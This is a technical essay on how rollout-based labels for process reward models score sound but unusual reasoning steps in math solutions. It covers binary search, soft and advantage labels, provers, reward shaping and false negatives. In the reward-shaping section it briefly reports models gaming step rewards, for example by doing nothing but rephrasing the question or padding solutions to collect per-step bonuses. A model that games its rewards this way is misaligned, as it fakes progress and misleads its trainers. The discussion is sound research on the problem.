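Sun, Li and colleagues instead combine the rollouts from neighbouring steps. The value of a prefix equals the average value after the next step, over all the next steps the model might write. Rollouts from the next step therefore give some information about the current one, and a weighted average of the two estimates can have lower variance. In a simulation, eight combined rollouts were about as precise as ten ordinary ones. On the 500 MATH problems, choosing among 32 solutions with the resulting reward model gave 25.8% accuracy, compared with 23.6% without combining rollouts.

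The combined estimate stays unbiased only if the same model writes the next step and the rollouts, as in their experiments. Even then, a wrong next step can lower the label of a sound one. Suppose a solution continues "Each game removes one player" with "so 64 players need 64 games", and no rollout from there reaches the correct answer. With a weight of 0.9 on the current step and 0.1 on the next, the label of the sound step falls from 0.75 to 0.675.

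### What binary search assumes

Luo and colleagues state that their search assumes no false positives or negatives. More precisely, it assumes that at least one rollout succeeds from every point before the first error and that none succeeds from any point after it. The success rate can otherwise rise or fall before the error. In one of their examples, the success rate is 0.25 after the fourth step, 0.5 after the sixth and 0 after the seventh, and the search correctly identifies the seventh step as the first error.

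Rollouts measure whether the completer can still reach the answer, and that can change in either direction with each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* therefore models a chance that each step breaks a valid line of reasoning and a chance that it repairs a broken one. The assumption that a solution stays wrong after its first error seems natural because it holds for logical errors in a written solution. Jia and colleagues define a prefix as erroneous if it contains a logical error, so every longer prefix is erroneous too.

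A correct but unusual step can also cause a temporary drop. Suppose a solution to the tournament problem counts eliminated players but makes a subtraction error near the end. The completer is weaker than in the earlier example and can't use the elimination idea until the solution spells it out. The counts are again invented.

| Step | Successful rollouts (invented) | Hard label from checking every step | Label from binary search |
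|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 64 players | 5 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The tournament ends with one winner | 5 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. No game ends in a draw | 5 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Each game removes one player | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. So the number of games equals the number of players removed | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Everyone but the winner is removed | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. That makes 64 − 1 = 62 players | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
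| 8. The answer is 62 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The search checks step 4 first, finds no successful rollouts, and moves to the earlier steps. Checks at steps 2 and 3 succeed, so it marks step 4 as the first error. It never checks steps 5 and 6, where successful rollouts would have shown that step 4 was not an error. Sun, Du and colleagues label every step after the first error as incorrect, so their scheme turns one false negative into three. If training uses only the steps up to the first error, steps 5 and 6 get no label, but the unusual step is still labeled a mistake.

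Chance alone can produce the same result. If step 4 had a true value of 0.1, the search would go wrong there 43% of the time. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) analyses searches in which each check may give a wrong result, and the simplest remedy is to repeat each check. The theory still assumes that the underlying probability only rises or only falls along the sequence. Repeating the check at step 4 would help if the step's value were low but positive, but not if this completer could never continue from there.

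The search is also unreliable on problems that the completer can hardly solve. If every check fails, the search marks the first step as the error, even if that step is sound. Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding problems that their model never solved in 32 attempts, along with those it always solved. But a problem with a 3% success rate passes this filter 62% of the time, and eight rollouts from its starting point all fail 78% of the time. The search will therefore often reject the first half of a sound solution unless that half makes the problem much easier.

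Such cases are common on hard problems. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled rollouts along wrong solutions by two small reasoning models. In more than half of these solutions, the success rate never rose above 0.1 at any point they checked, including the start. In the others, estimates of zero were common, and a higher rate could follow a zero.

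To avoid mistaking a temporary drop for the decisive error, Subhnil and colleagues use the highest success rate at the current step or any later one. They place the point of no return at the first step where this maximum is 0.1 or less. In the table, the maximum is still 7/8 at step 4 and falls to zero only at step 7, where the subtraction error occurs. The rule therefore does not mark the unusual step as the error, but it requires checks throughout the rest of the solution, which removes most of the saving from binary search. Subhnil and colleagues checked the first two steps and then every second step, with at least four rollouts per check.

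## Are rollout labels really indifferent to the path taken?

Rollout labels don't use a written solution, so a step's wording can affect its label only by changing how often the completer's final answers are right. This is the basis for the claim that the labels are indifferent to the path taken, and part of that claim has a short proof.

### The argument for indifference

If a step has value p, then with N rollouts its hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and its soft label averages p. Neither expression contains a reference step or any measure of how common the step is, so two prefixes with the same value have the same label distribution, however different they look. For example, if a completer succeeds 90% of the time whether the solution opens by counting the first round, counting eliminated players or splitting the draw into halves, all three openings get an average soft label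 of 0.9, even if nobody ever wrote down two of them.

For hard labels, there is a stronger result. Call a prefix sound if every step in it is sound, and suppose the completer reaches the correct answer from every sound prefix with probability at least q, where q is above zero. All N rollouts from such a prefix fail with probability at most (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so among M sound steps, the probability that any gets a hard label of 0 is at most

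M(1 − q)^N

This bound shrinks to zero as N grows. With enough rollouts, no sound step gets a hard label of 0, so a 0 means that the prefix contains an error.

The number of rollouts needed can be large. For 1,000 sound steps, keeping the bound below 1% takes 110 rollouts per step when q = 0.1 and 1,146 when q = 0.01.

The assumption about the completer looks modest. A solver can always reach the right answer from a sound prefix, if only by ignoring the prefix and writing out the usual solution. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so it has a nonzero chance of doing this, provided the solution fits within the length limit.

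But the same reasoning applies to false prefixes. After "The first round has 64 games", the completer might notice the mistake and count again. With enough rollouts, false steps will also get a hard label of 1, so a label of 1 doesn't show that a step is sound. Hard labels reject false steps in practice only because the program stops after about eight rollouts.

### How the completer affects the label

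The value p depends on the completer as well as the prefix. In the previous section's invented counts, "Each game removes one player" led to six successes out of eight with one completer and none with a weaker one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, that a rollout label depends on what the completer does after the step. The completer may fail after a correct step or repair a wrong one.

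Rarity alone doesn't lower a step's label, because the program gives the step to the completer and measures only what follows. Even if the completer would write the elimination argument only once in a thousand attempts, the argument can still get a perfect label if the completer can continue correctly from it.

The labels still depend on how well the completer can continue a solution, and it probably does this less well for routes that were rare in its training data. Written solutions can therefore influence the labels even though they don't appear in the formula. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained the completer for *Math-Shepherd* on three passes through MetaMATH, a synthetic collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. If worked solutions mostly count rounds, a completer trained on them will get better at counting rounds. Its labels can then favour the routes it handles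 well, even if they don't depend on wording.

This dependence can also favor unusual steps. With 100 players, counting by rounds gets messy, so a completer might well succeed more often after the elimination step than after the usual one.

### One unusual step under five labels

Suppose a completer solves a problem 80% of the time from the current prefix, 90% of the time after the usual next step, and 50% of the time after an unusual one. Both steps are sound. The table gives the hard labels for eight rollouts and the values that the other labels approach as the number of rollouts grows.

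| Label | How to compute it | Usual step | Unusual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 if any rollout succeeds | 1, almost certainly | 1, with probability 99.6% |
| Soft label | Value after the step | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Advantage label | Value after minus value before | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Ratio | Value after divided by value before | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| Log ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio | +0.12 | −0.47 |

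The steps get the same hard label. The unusual step gets a lower soft label and a negative *advantage label*, which measures the change in value from before the step to after it. A false step that the completer repairs half the time would get the same five labels as the unusual step.

Even if every step that the completer might write is sound, some will get negative advantages unless they all have the same value. This is because a prefix's value is the average value of the possible next steps, weighted by how likely the completer is to write each one, so the advantages must average zero. In this example, 0.8 is the correct value for the prefix if the completer writes the usual step three quarters of the time and the unusual one otherwise, and the average advantage is then 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.

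In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) use the log ratio to train a model on pairs of candidate steps. They keep a pair if the two log ratios differ by more than 0.4, so that small errors in the estimates don't decide which step is better. The log ratios of the steps in the table differ by 0.59, so the model would learn to prefer the usual step over the unusual one, and more rollouts would only confirm the preference.

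It is also possible to choose a label between the soft and hard ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, derive one for training that penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point. For a step of value p, their formula reduces to

(1/η) ln(1 − p + p·e^η)

where η is a positive constant. As η approaches zero, this becomes the soft label, and for very large η it approaches 1 whenever p is above zero, as the hard label does with unlimited rollouts. At η = 5, the usual step gets 0.98 and the unusual one 0.86, a much smaller gap than 0.9 and 0.5. In best-of-N selection, a reward model trained on these labels was about 1% more accurate than earlier ones on grade-school problems and 2–3% more accurate on competition problems. But false steps that the completer sometimes repairs gain from a larger η too.

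### Measuring progress with a second model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for using advantages instead of values. One of their reasons comes from beam search, in which a program extends several partial solutions and keeps only the best. Suppose one partial solution has a high chance of success and its next step lowers that chance by 0.05, while a less promising one has a next step that raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by value can keep the harmful step and drop the helpful one, because the value mixes the quality of the step with that of the prefix before it. The advantage separates the two by measuring how much the step changes the chance of success.

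It still has to be some model's advantage. Setlur and colleagues show that rewarding a model for its own advantages leads to the same training updates as rewarding only its final answers, since standard reinforcement learning already computes these advantages. They therefore measure progress with a separate completer, called the *prover*, and train a *process advantage verifier* to predict the prover's advantages. During training, each step gets the weight

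Q + αA

where Q is the value of the step for the model in training, A is the step's advantage under the prover, and α is a constant that sets the balance.

The choice of prover can change the score of an unusual step. If the prover can reliably complete the elimination argument, its chance of success might rise from 0.8 to 0.95 after the step. The step would then get an advantage of +0.15, even though the model in training does worse from there. A prover that has only ever counted rounds would give the step a negative advantage. The score therefore still depends on which methods a model can use well, but that model is now the prover.

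A very strong prover might seem fairer, because it could finish from any sound step. Setlur and colleagues explain why this doesn't work with *best-of-K* provers, which write K solutions and keep a correct one if there is any. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, the best of K succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − Q)^K

This is also the chance of getting a hard label of 1 from K rollouts. With K = 4, the three values in the example (0.8, 0.9 and 0.5) become 0.9984, 0.9999 and 0.9375, and the unusual step's advantage shrinks from −0.3 to −0.06. With K = 32, the unusual step's advantage is practically zero, but so are nearly all the others, including those of any false step that the underlying model can repair reasonably often. A large K therefore removes the penalty on unusual steps only by removing the distinction between most steps. A moderate K is more useful when the underlying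 model is weak, because it magnifies small differences. With K = 4, a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 becomes a rise from 0.19 to 0.34.

According to the theory, a good prover's advantages vary widely across the steps that the trained model writes and don't conflict too much with the model's own advantages. The second condition limits how far a prover can favour unfamiliar routes. If the prover gives a high advantage to a step that the trained model can't continue, the two parts of the weight conflict.

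The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. Best-of-4 was the best prover for the smallest model, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. For the 27-billion model, a 9-billion prover worked better than the 27-billion model itself. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone.

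The 2-billion model trained on progress rewards was also more likely to produce at least one correct solution in N attempts, for every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on outcomes alone was less likely to do so than it had been after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Setlur and colleagues suspect that its solutions had become less varied. These results are encouraging for unusual routes, although the measure counts correct answers rather than distinct arguments.

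*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compared progress labels, which have the form Q + αA, with plain soft labels on the same 80,000 solutions. The reward model trained with progress labels scored 49.6 on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgment, and the one trained with soft labels scored 38.8. Progress labels required generating 2.4 times as much text, because both the original model and the prover had to produce rollouts.

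### Relative progress in GenPRM

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns progress into a yes-or-no label. The researchers had noticed that many steps with at least one successful rollout were wrong. Their method, *relative progress estimation*, divides the value after a step by the value before it and accepts the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. The estimates come from 32 to 128 rollouts per step, with more for harder problems.

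The unusual step in the example fails this test because its ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. The penalty doesn't carry over to the next step. If the value then recovers from 0.5 to 0.9, the next step has a ratio of 1.8 and passes easily.

The cutoff of 0.8 gave the best result on ProcessBench, an F1 score of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. Requiring that the value never fall (a ratio of at least 1) lowered the score to 72.3, so tolerating small drops helped. Zhao and colleagues also tried using the difference between the values, called the advantage, instead of the ratio. A much more tolerant rule, which accepts any step whose advantage is at least −0.5 and so would accept the unusual step, scored 74.3. That is less than one point below the best result, a gap that could be chance.

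As another safeguard in the published model, a language model also judges every step, and Zhao and colleagues discard the whole solution if its judgment disagrees with the rollout label on any step. If the language model accepts the elimination argument but the ratio marks it wrong, the reward model isn't trained on that step as either right or wrong. This filter removes about half the candidate solutions.

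### When a penalty on one step cancels out

The penalty of −0.3 matters less if later steps make up for it, and with exact values they do. Suppose the completer finishes both routes correctly in one more step, so the value ends at 1. The advantages are +0.1 and +0.1 along the usual route, and −0.3 and +0.5 along the unusual one. Both add up to +0.2 because the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value of 1 minus the starting value of 0.8. Any correct solution gets this same total, whatever its route, and any solution with a wrong answer gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

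This cancellation is a special case of *potential-based reward shaping*. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help a learner when the main reward is rare. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prefix and the action is the next step. They found that it is always safe to add a reward of the form

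F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state, and γ is the rate at which the learner discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the terms cancel along the whole path and leave the final potential minus the initial one. The usual condition is to set the potential to zero at the end, so the total is −Φ(s₀) for every path from the starting state s₀. Adding the same constant to every path can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that additions of any other kind can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task, apart from simple rescaling of the reward.

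Step values used directly as rewards don't have this form. In the example they add up to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for the usual route and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the unusual one. A solution that restates the question four times, keeping the value at 0.8, and then gives a wrong answer gets 3.2, more than either correct route. Setlur and colleagues saw something similar when they used a strong prover's values as rewards. Their models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that, in general, a bonus the learner can collect at every step favours longer paths and later endings.

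One remedy, used in *Stop Summation* (2025), is to replace the sum of the rewards with the minimum reward from a step onward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that this substantially reduces the exploitation of process reward models. Padding a solution by restating the question would then gain nothing. But if the rewards were soft labels, the unusual route's first step, though sound, would set its minimum at 0.5, against 0.9 for the usual route, and no later success could raise it.

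The cancellation also requires accurate values at the end of the solution. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned potential doesn't automatically meet the terminal condition, so the designer has to impose it. If a reward model gives the last step of a correct elimination argument 0.7 instead of 1, the advantages add up to −0.1 instead of +0.2, and the total again depends on the route.

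Process advantage verifiers don't get the full guarantee, although Setlur and colleagues present them as related to potentials. Each step's weight includes only its own advantage under the prover, not those of later steps. An unusual step with an advantage of −0.3 therefore keeps that penalty even if the next step gains 0.5. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, uses potentials to justify the form of its reward but doesn't claim that its training procedure preserves the best policy. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats shaping as a model of what a good step signal should look like, because the true values are unknown.

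Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the best policy, not how the learner reaches it. A model that always counts rounds correctly and one that always counts eliminated players correctly are equally good, and shaping doesn't determine which one training produces. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for some common learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A poor choice of potential can therefore slow learning. Similarly, a language model might give up the elimination argument early in training, before it has practiced enough to finish it reliably.

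### Should a step label measure value or correctness?

Whether −0.3 is a mistake depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Wang and colleagues define quality as potential because, they argue, the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. They admit that this definition introduces some noise. Li, Huang and colleagues go further and treat the probability of success as the quantity to estimate, so the only noise comes from using too few rollouts. On their view, 0.5 is the right label for the unusual step if the completer succeeds half the time.

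Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish between value models, which predict future success, and process reward models, which should judge whether the current step is correct. Correctness is a fixed fact about the step, so they object to giving completely correct steps soft labels below 1. They argue that such labels make it harder for the reward model to tell good steps from bad ones. Xie and colleagues agree that correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and shouldn't vary with the model that continues it. Under Jia and colleagues' test, which doesn't mention a solver, a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before.

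Defenders of value can reply that correctness gives too little guidance. A model could restate the question, or derive one true but irrelevant fact after another, and every step would be correct. Setlur and colleagues add that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, and that step rewards are meant to help it do so. If a model fails half the time after the elimination step, it makes sense to consider this when deciding what that model should write next. Outcome rewards also favour the usual step here, since the model earns them more often after it.

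The best reply from the other side is that a solution's author or reader is often not the completer. When a reward model checks a strong model's argument, it is irrelevant that a weaker completer couldn't have finished it. Rollouts from one completer converge on that completer's value, so more sampling can't remove the difference between value and correctness. That difference is a bias, although Xie and colleagues call the errors noise. A stronger completer doesn't remove it either, because while it brings the values of sound steps closer to 1, it also repairs more false steps and so raises their values.

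Both sides have a point, because value is the better target for guiding a particular model's search and correctness is the better target for checking an argument. The distinction matters a great deal for unconventional steps. A low value means only that this completer does badly from that step, but a reward model trained on the label may learn to treat the step as an error. For sound steps, hard labels are the closest that plain rollouts come to a judgment of correctness. Despite their objections to rollout labels, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues recommend accepting a step if any of eight rollouts succeeds.

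Another option is to keep both labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains a model on a correctness label from a language model judge and a separate value label from rollouts. If the judge recognized the unusual step as sound, the step would be labeled 1 for correctness and 0.5 for value. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a discounted reward for the final answer to the step's own reward, which can again hide the difference between correctness and value. With a discount of 0.9, a sound step followed by a failed rollout would score 1 + 0 = 1, and an unsound step followed by a successful one would score 0 + 0.9 = 0.9.

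## When do rollouts mark a sound step as wrong?

A sound step gets a bad label when the completer fails to finish the solution from it. Xie and colleagues consider these false negatives harder to correct than false positives. A judge can often find the repair in the text when a rollout succeeds by fixing a wrong step, but a failure after a sound step looks much like one that the step caused. Knowing why completers fail helps determine whether unusual sound steps are mislabeled more often than ordinary ones.

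### Why a completer fails after a sound step

Sometimes the problem is just too hard for the completer. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, worked with problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had not solved in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model produced a correct solution, then measured how often it succeeded from different points along such solutions. On the five problems they plot, the success rate stays near zero until the solution states a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumps. With eight rollouts per step, most of the earlier steps would get a hard label of 0, although the same model wrote them on the way to a right answer. (The selection checked only final answers, so some of those steps may be unsound.)

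This kind of difficulty affects usual and unusual steps alike. It can even favour an unusual step. If the model rarely produces the key idea on its own but can often finish the solution once the idea is stated, the step that states it would get a large positive advantage.

A completer may also solve a problem easily by the usual method but be unable to use one particular idea, like the solver that has only ever counted rounds. This cause probably affects unconventional steps most, since the ideas a completer can't use are likely to be ones that were rare in its training.

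The completer may also drop a good idea before working it out. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined models that reason at length before answering and found that most of their wrong responses contained correct lines of thought. Many of these came early, and the models moved on without exploring them fully. According to *SmartSwitch* (2025), this switching is more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. A completer seems more likely to drop an unfamiliar idea than a familiar one, but neither study compared the two.

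Dropping the idea doesn't always hurt the label. Suppose the completer follows the idea with probability f, succeeds with probability s when it does, and succeeds with probability r when it goes back to its usual method. The step value is then

fs + (1 − f)r

On an easy problem that the completer solves 90% of the time without the idea (r = 0.9), the step still has a value of 0.55 if the completer follows the idea half the time and succeeds with it only 20% of the time. For the value to fall to 0.1, the completer would have to follow the idea at least eight times in nine and almost always fail with it. On a hard problem, the danger is that the completer rarely follows the idea. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the idea (s = 0.8) and 5% of the time without it (r = 0.05), the idea is by far the best approach, but a completer that follows it only 10% of the time gives the step a value of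 0.125. All eight rollouts then fail about a third of the time.

Completers sometimes keep using a strategy that works poorly for them. On one of the hard problems that Setlur, Wang and colleagues studied, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result in graph theory. The untrained model used the theorem in close to 90% of its continuations. The theorem was a poor strategy for that model, and training made the model use it less often.

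The remaining cause is chance, since all eight rollouts from a step can fail even when the completer sometimes reaches the correct answer from it. This is more likely for an unusual step than for a usual one only if the completer is less likely to reach the correct answer from the unusual step.

### Early false alarms and the completer's success rate

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared rollout labels with the human labels of ProcessBench. They ran four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the benchmark's 3,400 solutions and drew eight rollouts per step. They took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted error. A prediction is too early if it comes before the error that the experts found, or if the experts found no error. They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch to measure its success rate on that question.

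The early predictions were mostly on questions where that success rate was low, and the accurate ones were mostly on questions where it was high. This held for all four completers, which suggests that question difficulty causes most of the false negatives in this collection.

That does not rule out a bias in rollouts against unusual steps. Language models wrote the ProcessBench solutions, so most of them probably use methods that completers know well. If a completer could not use one idea on an otherwise easy question, we would see an early prediction at a high success rate. Such cases were less common, but nobody has reported whether those solutions were unusual. Checking them would be an easy first test.

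### Dividing by the success rate

Ding and colleagues argue that a strong and a weak completer should end up giving the same step the same label. They therefore correct for the completer's strength:

corrected label = min(step value / success rate on the question, 1)

This is the ratio that Sun, Du and colleagues compared with a cutoff, now used as a label in its own right.

Suppose a completer solves a hard question 12.5% of the time from scratch and 10% of the time after a sound step. The step's soft label is only 0.1, but its corrected label is 0.1/0.125 = 0.8, because the completer does almost as well after the step as before it.

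Suppose the completer solves the tournament problem 90% of the time from scratch, but only 10% of the time after "Each game removes one player". The corrected label is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the step still looks wrong. The correction adjusts for how hard the completer finds the question, but not for how hard it finds the approach that the step begins. Ding and colleagues did not test such a case, but the result follows from their formula.

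A correction for each route would be difficult to build because the obvious denominator, the completer's success rate when it has to use the elimination argument, is nearly the same as the value after the step that introduces the argument. The ratio would be near 1 for any idea, including a false one. Deciding whether to apply the correction to an idea therefore requires evidence from outside the rollouts that the idea is sound.

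*SCAN* applies the formula more narrowly than these examples suggest, only to steps within two of the first one without a successful rollout. Rollouts often still succeed for a step or two after an error, so the steps just before that point are suspect. Earlier steps get hard labels. A step with no successes stays at 0, so the correction can only lower a label compared with hard labelling. An unusual step with one successful rollout out of eight would normally get a hard label of 1, but on a question with a success rate of 0.9 it gets 0.14 if it comes just before the first step with no successes.

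The choice of data matters at least as much. Ding and colleagues run rollouts only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and only for questions on which the completer's success rate exceeds a cutoff. The hard question in the first example might never enter the training data. For questions above the cutoff, they accept every step of a solution that reaches the right answer, even if its route is unusual. A sound but unusual step therefore risks being marked wrong only if the solution later went wrong. In those solutions, the program stops checking at the first step from which no rollout succeeds, so it does not test whether the completer would have recovered one step later.

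When Ding and colleagues applied these measures to ProcessBench, the share of solutions with a wrong label fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for one Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for a Qwen completer. Much of this drop presumably came from leaving out questions that the completer could hardly solve, which avoids false negatives but does not correct any.

The headline training result is a rise in the ProcessBench F1 score from 19.9 to 59.1. This measures the effect of the whole training procedure, because the lower score belongs to the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted to judge steps without further training. A closer comparison is between two reward models trained on 100,000 examples each, with labels filtered by a larger model. The one trained with *SCAN*'s noise reduction scored 60.8, compared with 52.5 for the one trained without it. That gain is still substantial, and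 according to a separate test, part of it came from dividing by the success rate. The F1 score doesn't show whether unusual steps benefited, and the model that scored 59.1 still wrongly reported errors in about half of the error-free olympiad-level solutions.

Ding and colleagues found another source of false negatives. Adding some sets of synthetic problems made their reward model worse, and they suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, rollouts that solve the problem correctly count as failures, which lowers the score of every sound step.

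### Stronger completers and more rollouts

A stronger completer can use more ideas, so it should produce fewer false negatives. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared hard labels from four completers with PRM800K's human labels on a sample of 50 problems. Labels from two models with 7 billion parameters matched the human labels on 78.2% and 80.1% of steps, and labels from two models with 70 to 72 billion parameters matched on 83.4% and 84.7%.

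Xie and colleagues found no such trend. Across seven Qwen completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of hard labels on part of PRM800K ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the largest model was less accurate than the smallest. Some of these models specialize in mathematics and others don't, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Overall accuracy also counts false negatives and false positives together, so it does not show how often sound steps were marked as wrong.

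When Wang, Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the completer, more than 98% of steps got a positive label. Fewer than 2% of steps could therefore be false negatives, and unusual steps were at almost no risk of being wrongly rejected. But the labels hardly distinguished good steps from bad ones. *SCAN* similarly recommends matching the completer to the difficulty of the problem. That makes sense for reducing average noise, but a completer suited to the problem may still fail almost every time it has to continue from a particular idea.

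Drawing more rollouts corrects only the errors due to chance. If the completer finishes the elimination argument once in a thousand attempts, all 32 rollouts will still fail 97% of the time. The compute required also rises quickly. *SAPO* gives the example of 10,000 problems with ten solutions of eight steps each, which takes 800,000 rollouts at one per step. At 32 per step, the total is 25.6 million.

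### Using several completers

Another remedy is to accept a step if any of several completers succeeds, since completers with different training may have learned different methods. If one completer finishes the elimination argument 2% of the time and another 40% of the time, sixteen rollouts from the first will all fail 72% of the time, but eight rollouts from each will all fail only 1.4% of the time. Both options take about the same compute if the models are of similar size. When a step is difficult for one model but not for another, using a different completer helps much more than drawing more samples from the same one.

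Adding completers under this rule also makes a false step more likely to pass, because any of them might repair it. Suppose one completer recovers from the false step "The first round has 64 games" 5% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. The step then passes in 34% of cases with eight rollouts from the first completer alone, and in 71% with eight from each.

Wang, Liu and colleagues combined a weak and a strong completer, keeping a step only if both gave it the same hard label. The labels they kept were right 94–95% of the time, far more often than those of any single completer. But if only the strong completer can continue from an unusual step, the step drops out of the data, and a reward model does not learn whether it is right or wrong.

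Their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of what the more generous rule would do. One weak and one strong completer were right on 78.2% and 83.4% of steps, and when they agreed, they were right 94.1% of the time. These figures imply that the two disagreed on about 30% of steps and that the strong completer was right in just under 60% of those cases. If nearly all the disagreements were steps where the strong completer succeeded and the weak one failed, accepting every disputed step would let in many sound steps and almost as many false ones.

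By the same calculation, the two strong completers disagree on only about 4% of steps and are both wrong on about 14%. A second completer apparently helps little if it resembles the first, and using more than two brought no significant improvement in Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests. The sample was small, and these estimates cover all steps, not just unusual ones. For unusual steps, the benefit of a second completer probably depends on whether it can use different methods from the first, and pairing a weak completer with a strong one doesn't guarantee that.

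Xie and colleagues keep the rollouts unchanged and use the reward model to correct its own training labels. After a first round of training, they replace a label with the model's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, then train again. This could correct the label of a sound but unusual step if the model had learned from other solutions that such steps are fine, but the model learned from the same kind of labels it is supposed to correct. The procedure raised the average F1 score on ProcessBench from 44.3 to 57.4, mostly by finding more errors. On the competition problems from MATH, the share of errors found rose from 41.9% to 55.2%, while the share of error-free solutions accepted rose only from 78.5% to 79.8%, which gives little sign that the procedure corrected the labels of many sound steps.

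### How well do models continue unfamiliar reasoning?

No study appears to have measured whether false negatives are more common when sound steps are more unusual. The closest evidence comes from models that continue reasoning they did not generate.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave each of ten open models mathematics problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts. Each model continued from a prefix, which was the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On problems that were hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of hard problems, success rates ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%, but on average 18.6% of the prefixes already contained the right answer. Some models even rejected a correct answer they had been given and continued with incorrect reasoning.

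Much good reasoning would get low soft labels from these completers, which is a problem for rollout labels. Difficulty seems to be a larger cause than unfamiliarity, because the models did no better with reasoning from the model whose solutions they had learned from, which should have been familiar to them. The results also concern long stretches of reasoning, which can include false starts, and Li and Goyal did not sort the prefixes by method.

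Li and Goyal trained two small models with GRPO, which made the models 8.3–8.7% better at building on a stronger model's reasoning. Such training might also make a completer's rollouts less likely to mark sound but unusual steps as wrong, though nobody seems to have tried it for that purpose.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues got more encouraging results. They trained their Llama model to complete partial solutions by a Qwen model, and this worked about as well as training it to complete its own. The Llama model must have reached the right answer from Qwen's prefixes often enough to learn from them. But models from different families may well solve a problem by the same method, so a prefix from a different model isn't necessarily unusual.

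In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 20 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and sorted them into distinct methods. One geometry problem had five methods, of which a Qwen2.5 model found two in 32 attempts. On a combinatorics problem, it found one of four. They then trained the model with extra weight on correct solutions that used rare methods, and it found all five methods for the geometry problem and three of the four for the combinatorics problem.

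So the model could use at least some of the missing methods after training. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how often the untrained model succeeded when given the first step of a missing method.

### An experiment on unusual steps

The missing experiment would start from problems with several known methods, like those Hu and colleagues collected. The experimenters would write a full solution using each method, in steps of similar size. Experts who had not seen any rollout results would check that every step was sound.

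The experimenters would also need to measure how unusual each method is for each completer. They could sample several hundred solutions per problem from each completer, starting from scratch, and have a judge model group them by method, as Hu and colleagues do during training. A method is conventional for a completer if it accounts for half the samples and unconventional if it never appears.

They would then cut each solution after the step that introduces its method and draw 128 rollouts from there with each of several completers. That is enough to estimate the step's value well and to calculate how often all eight rollouts in a set of eight would fail. Comparing different methods on the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, which existing studies do not do. The judge could also record whether each rollout follows the method or drops it, to show whether a completer fails because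 it can't use the idea or because it abandons it. Rewriting some of the solutions in the completer's own style would help show whether the idea or the wording is what the completer finds unfamiliar.

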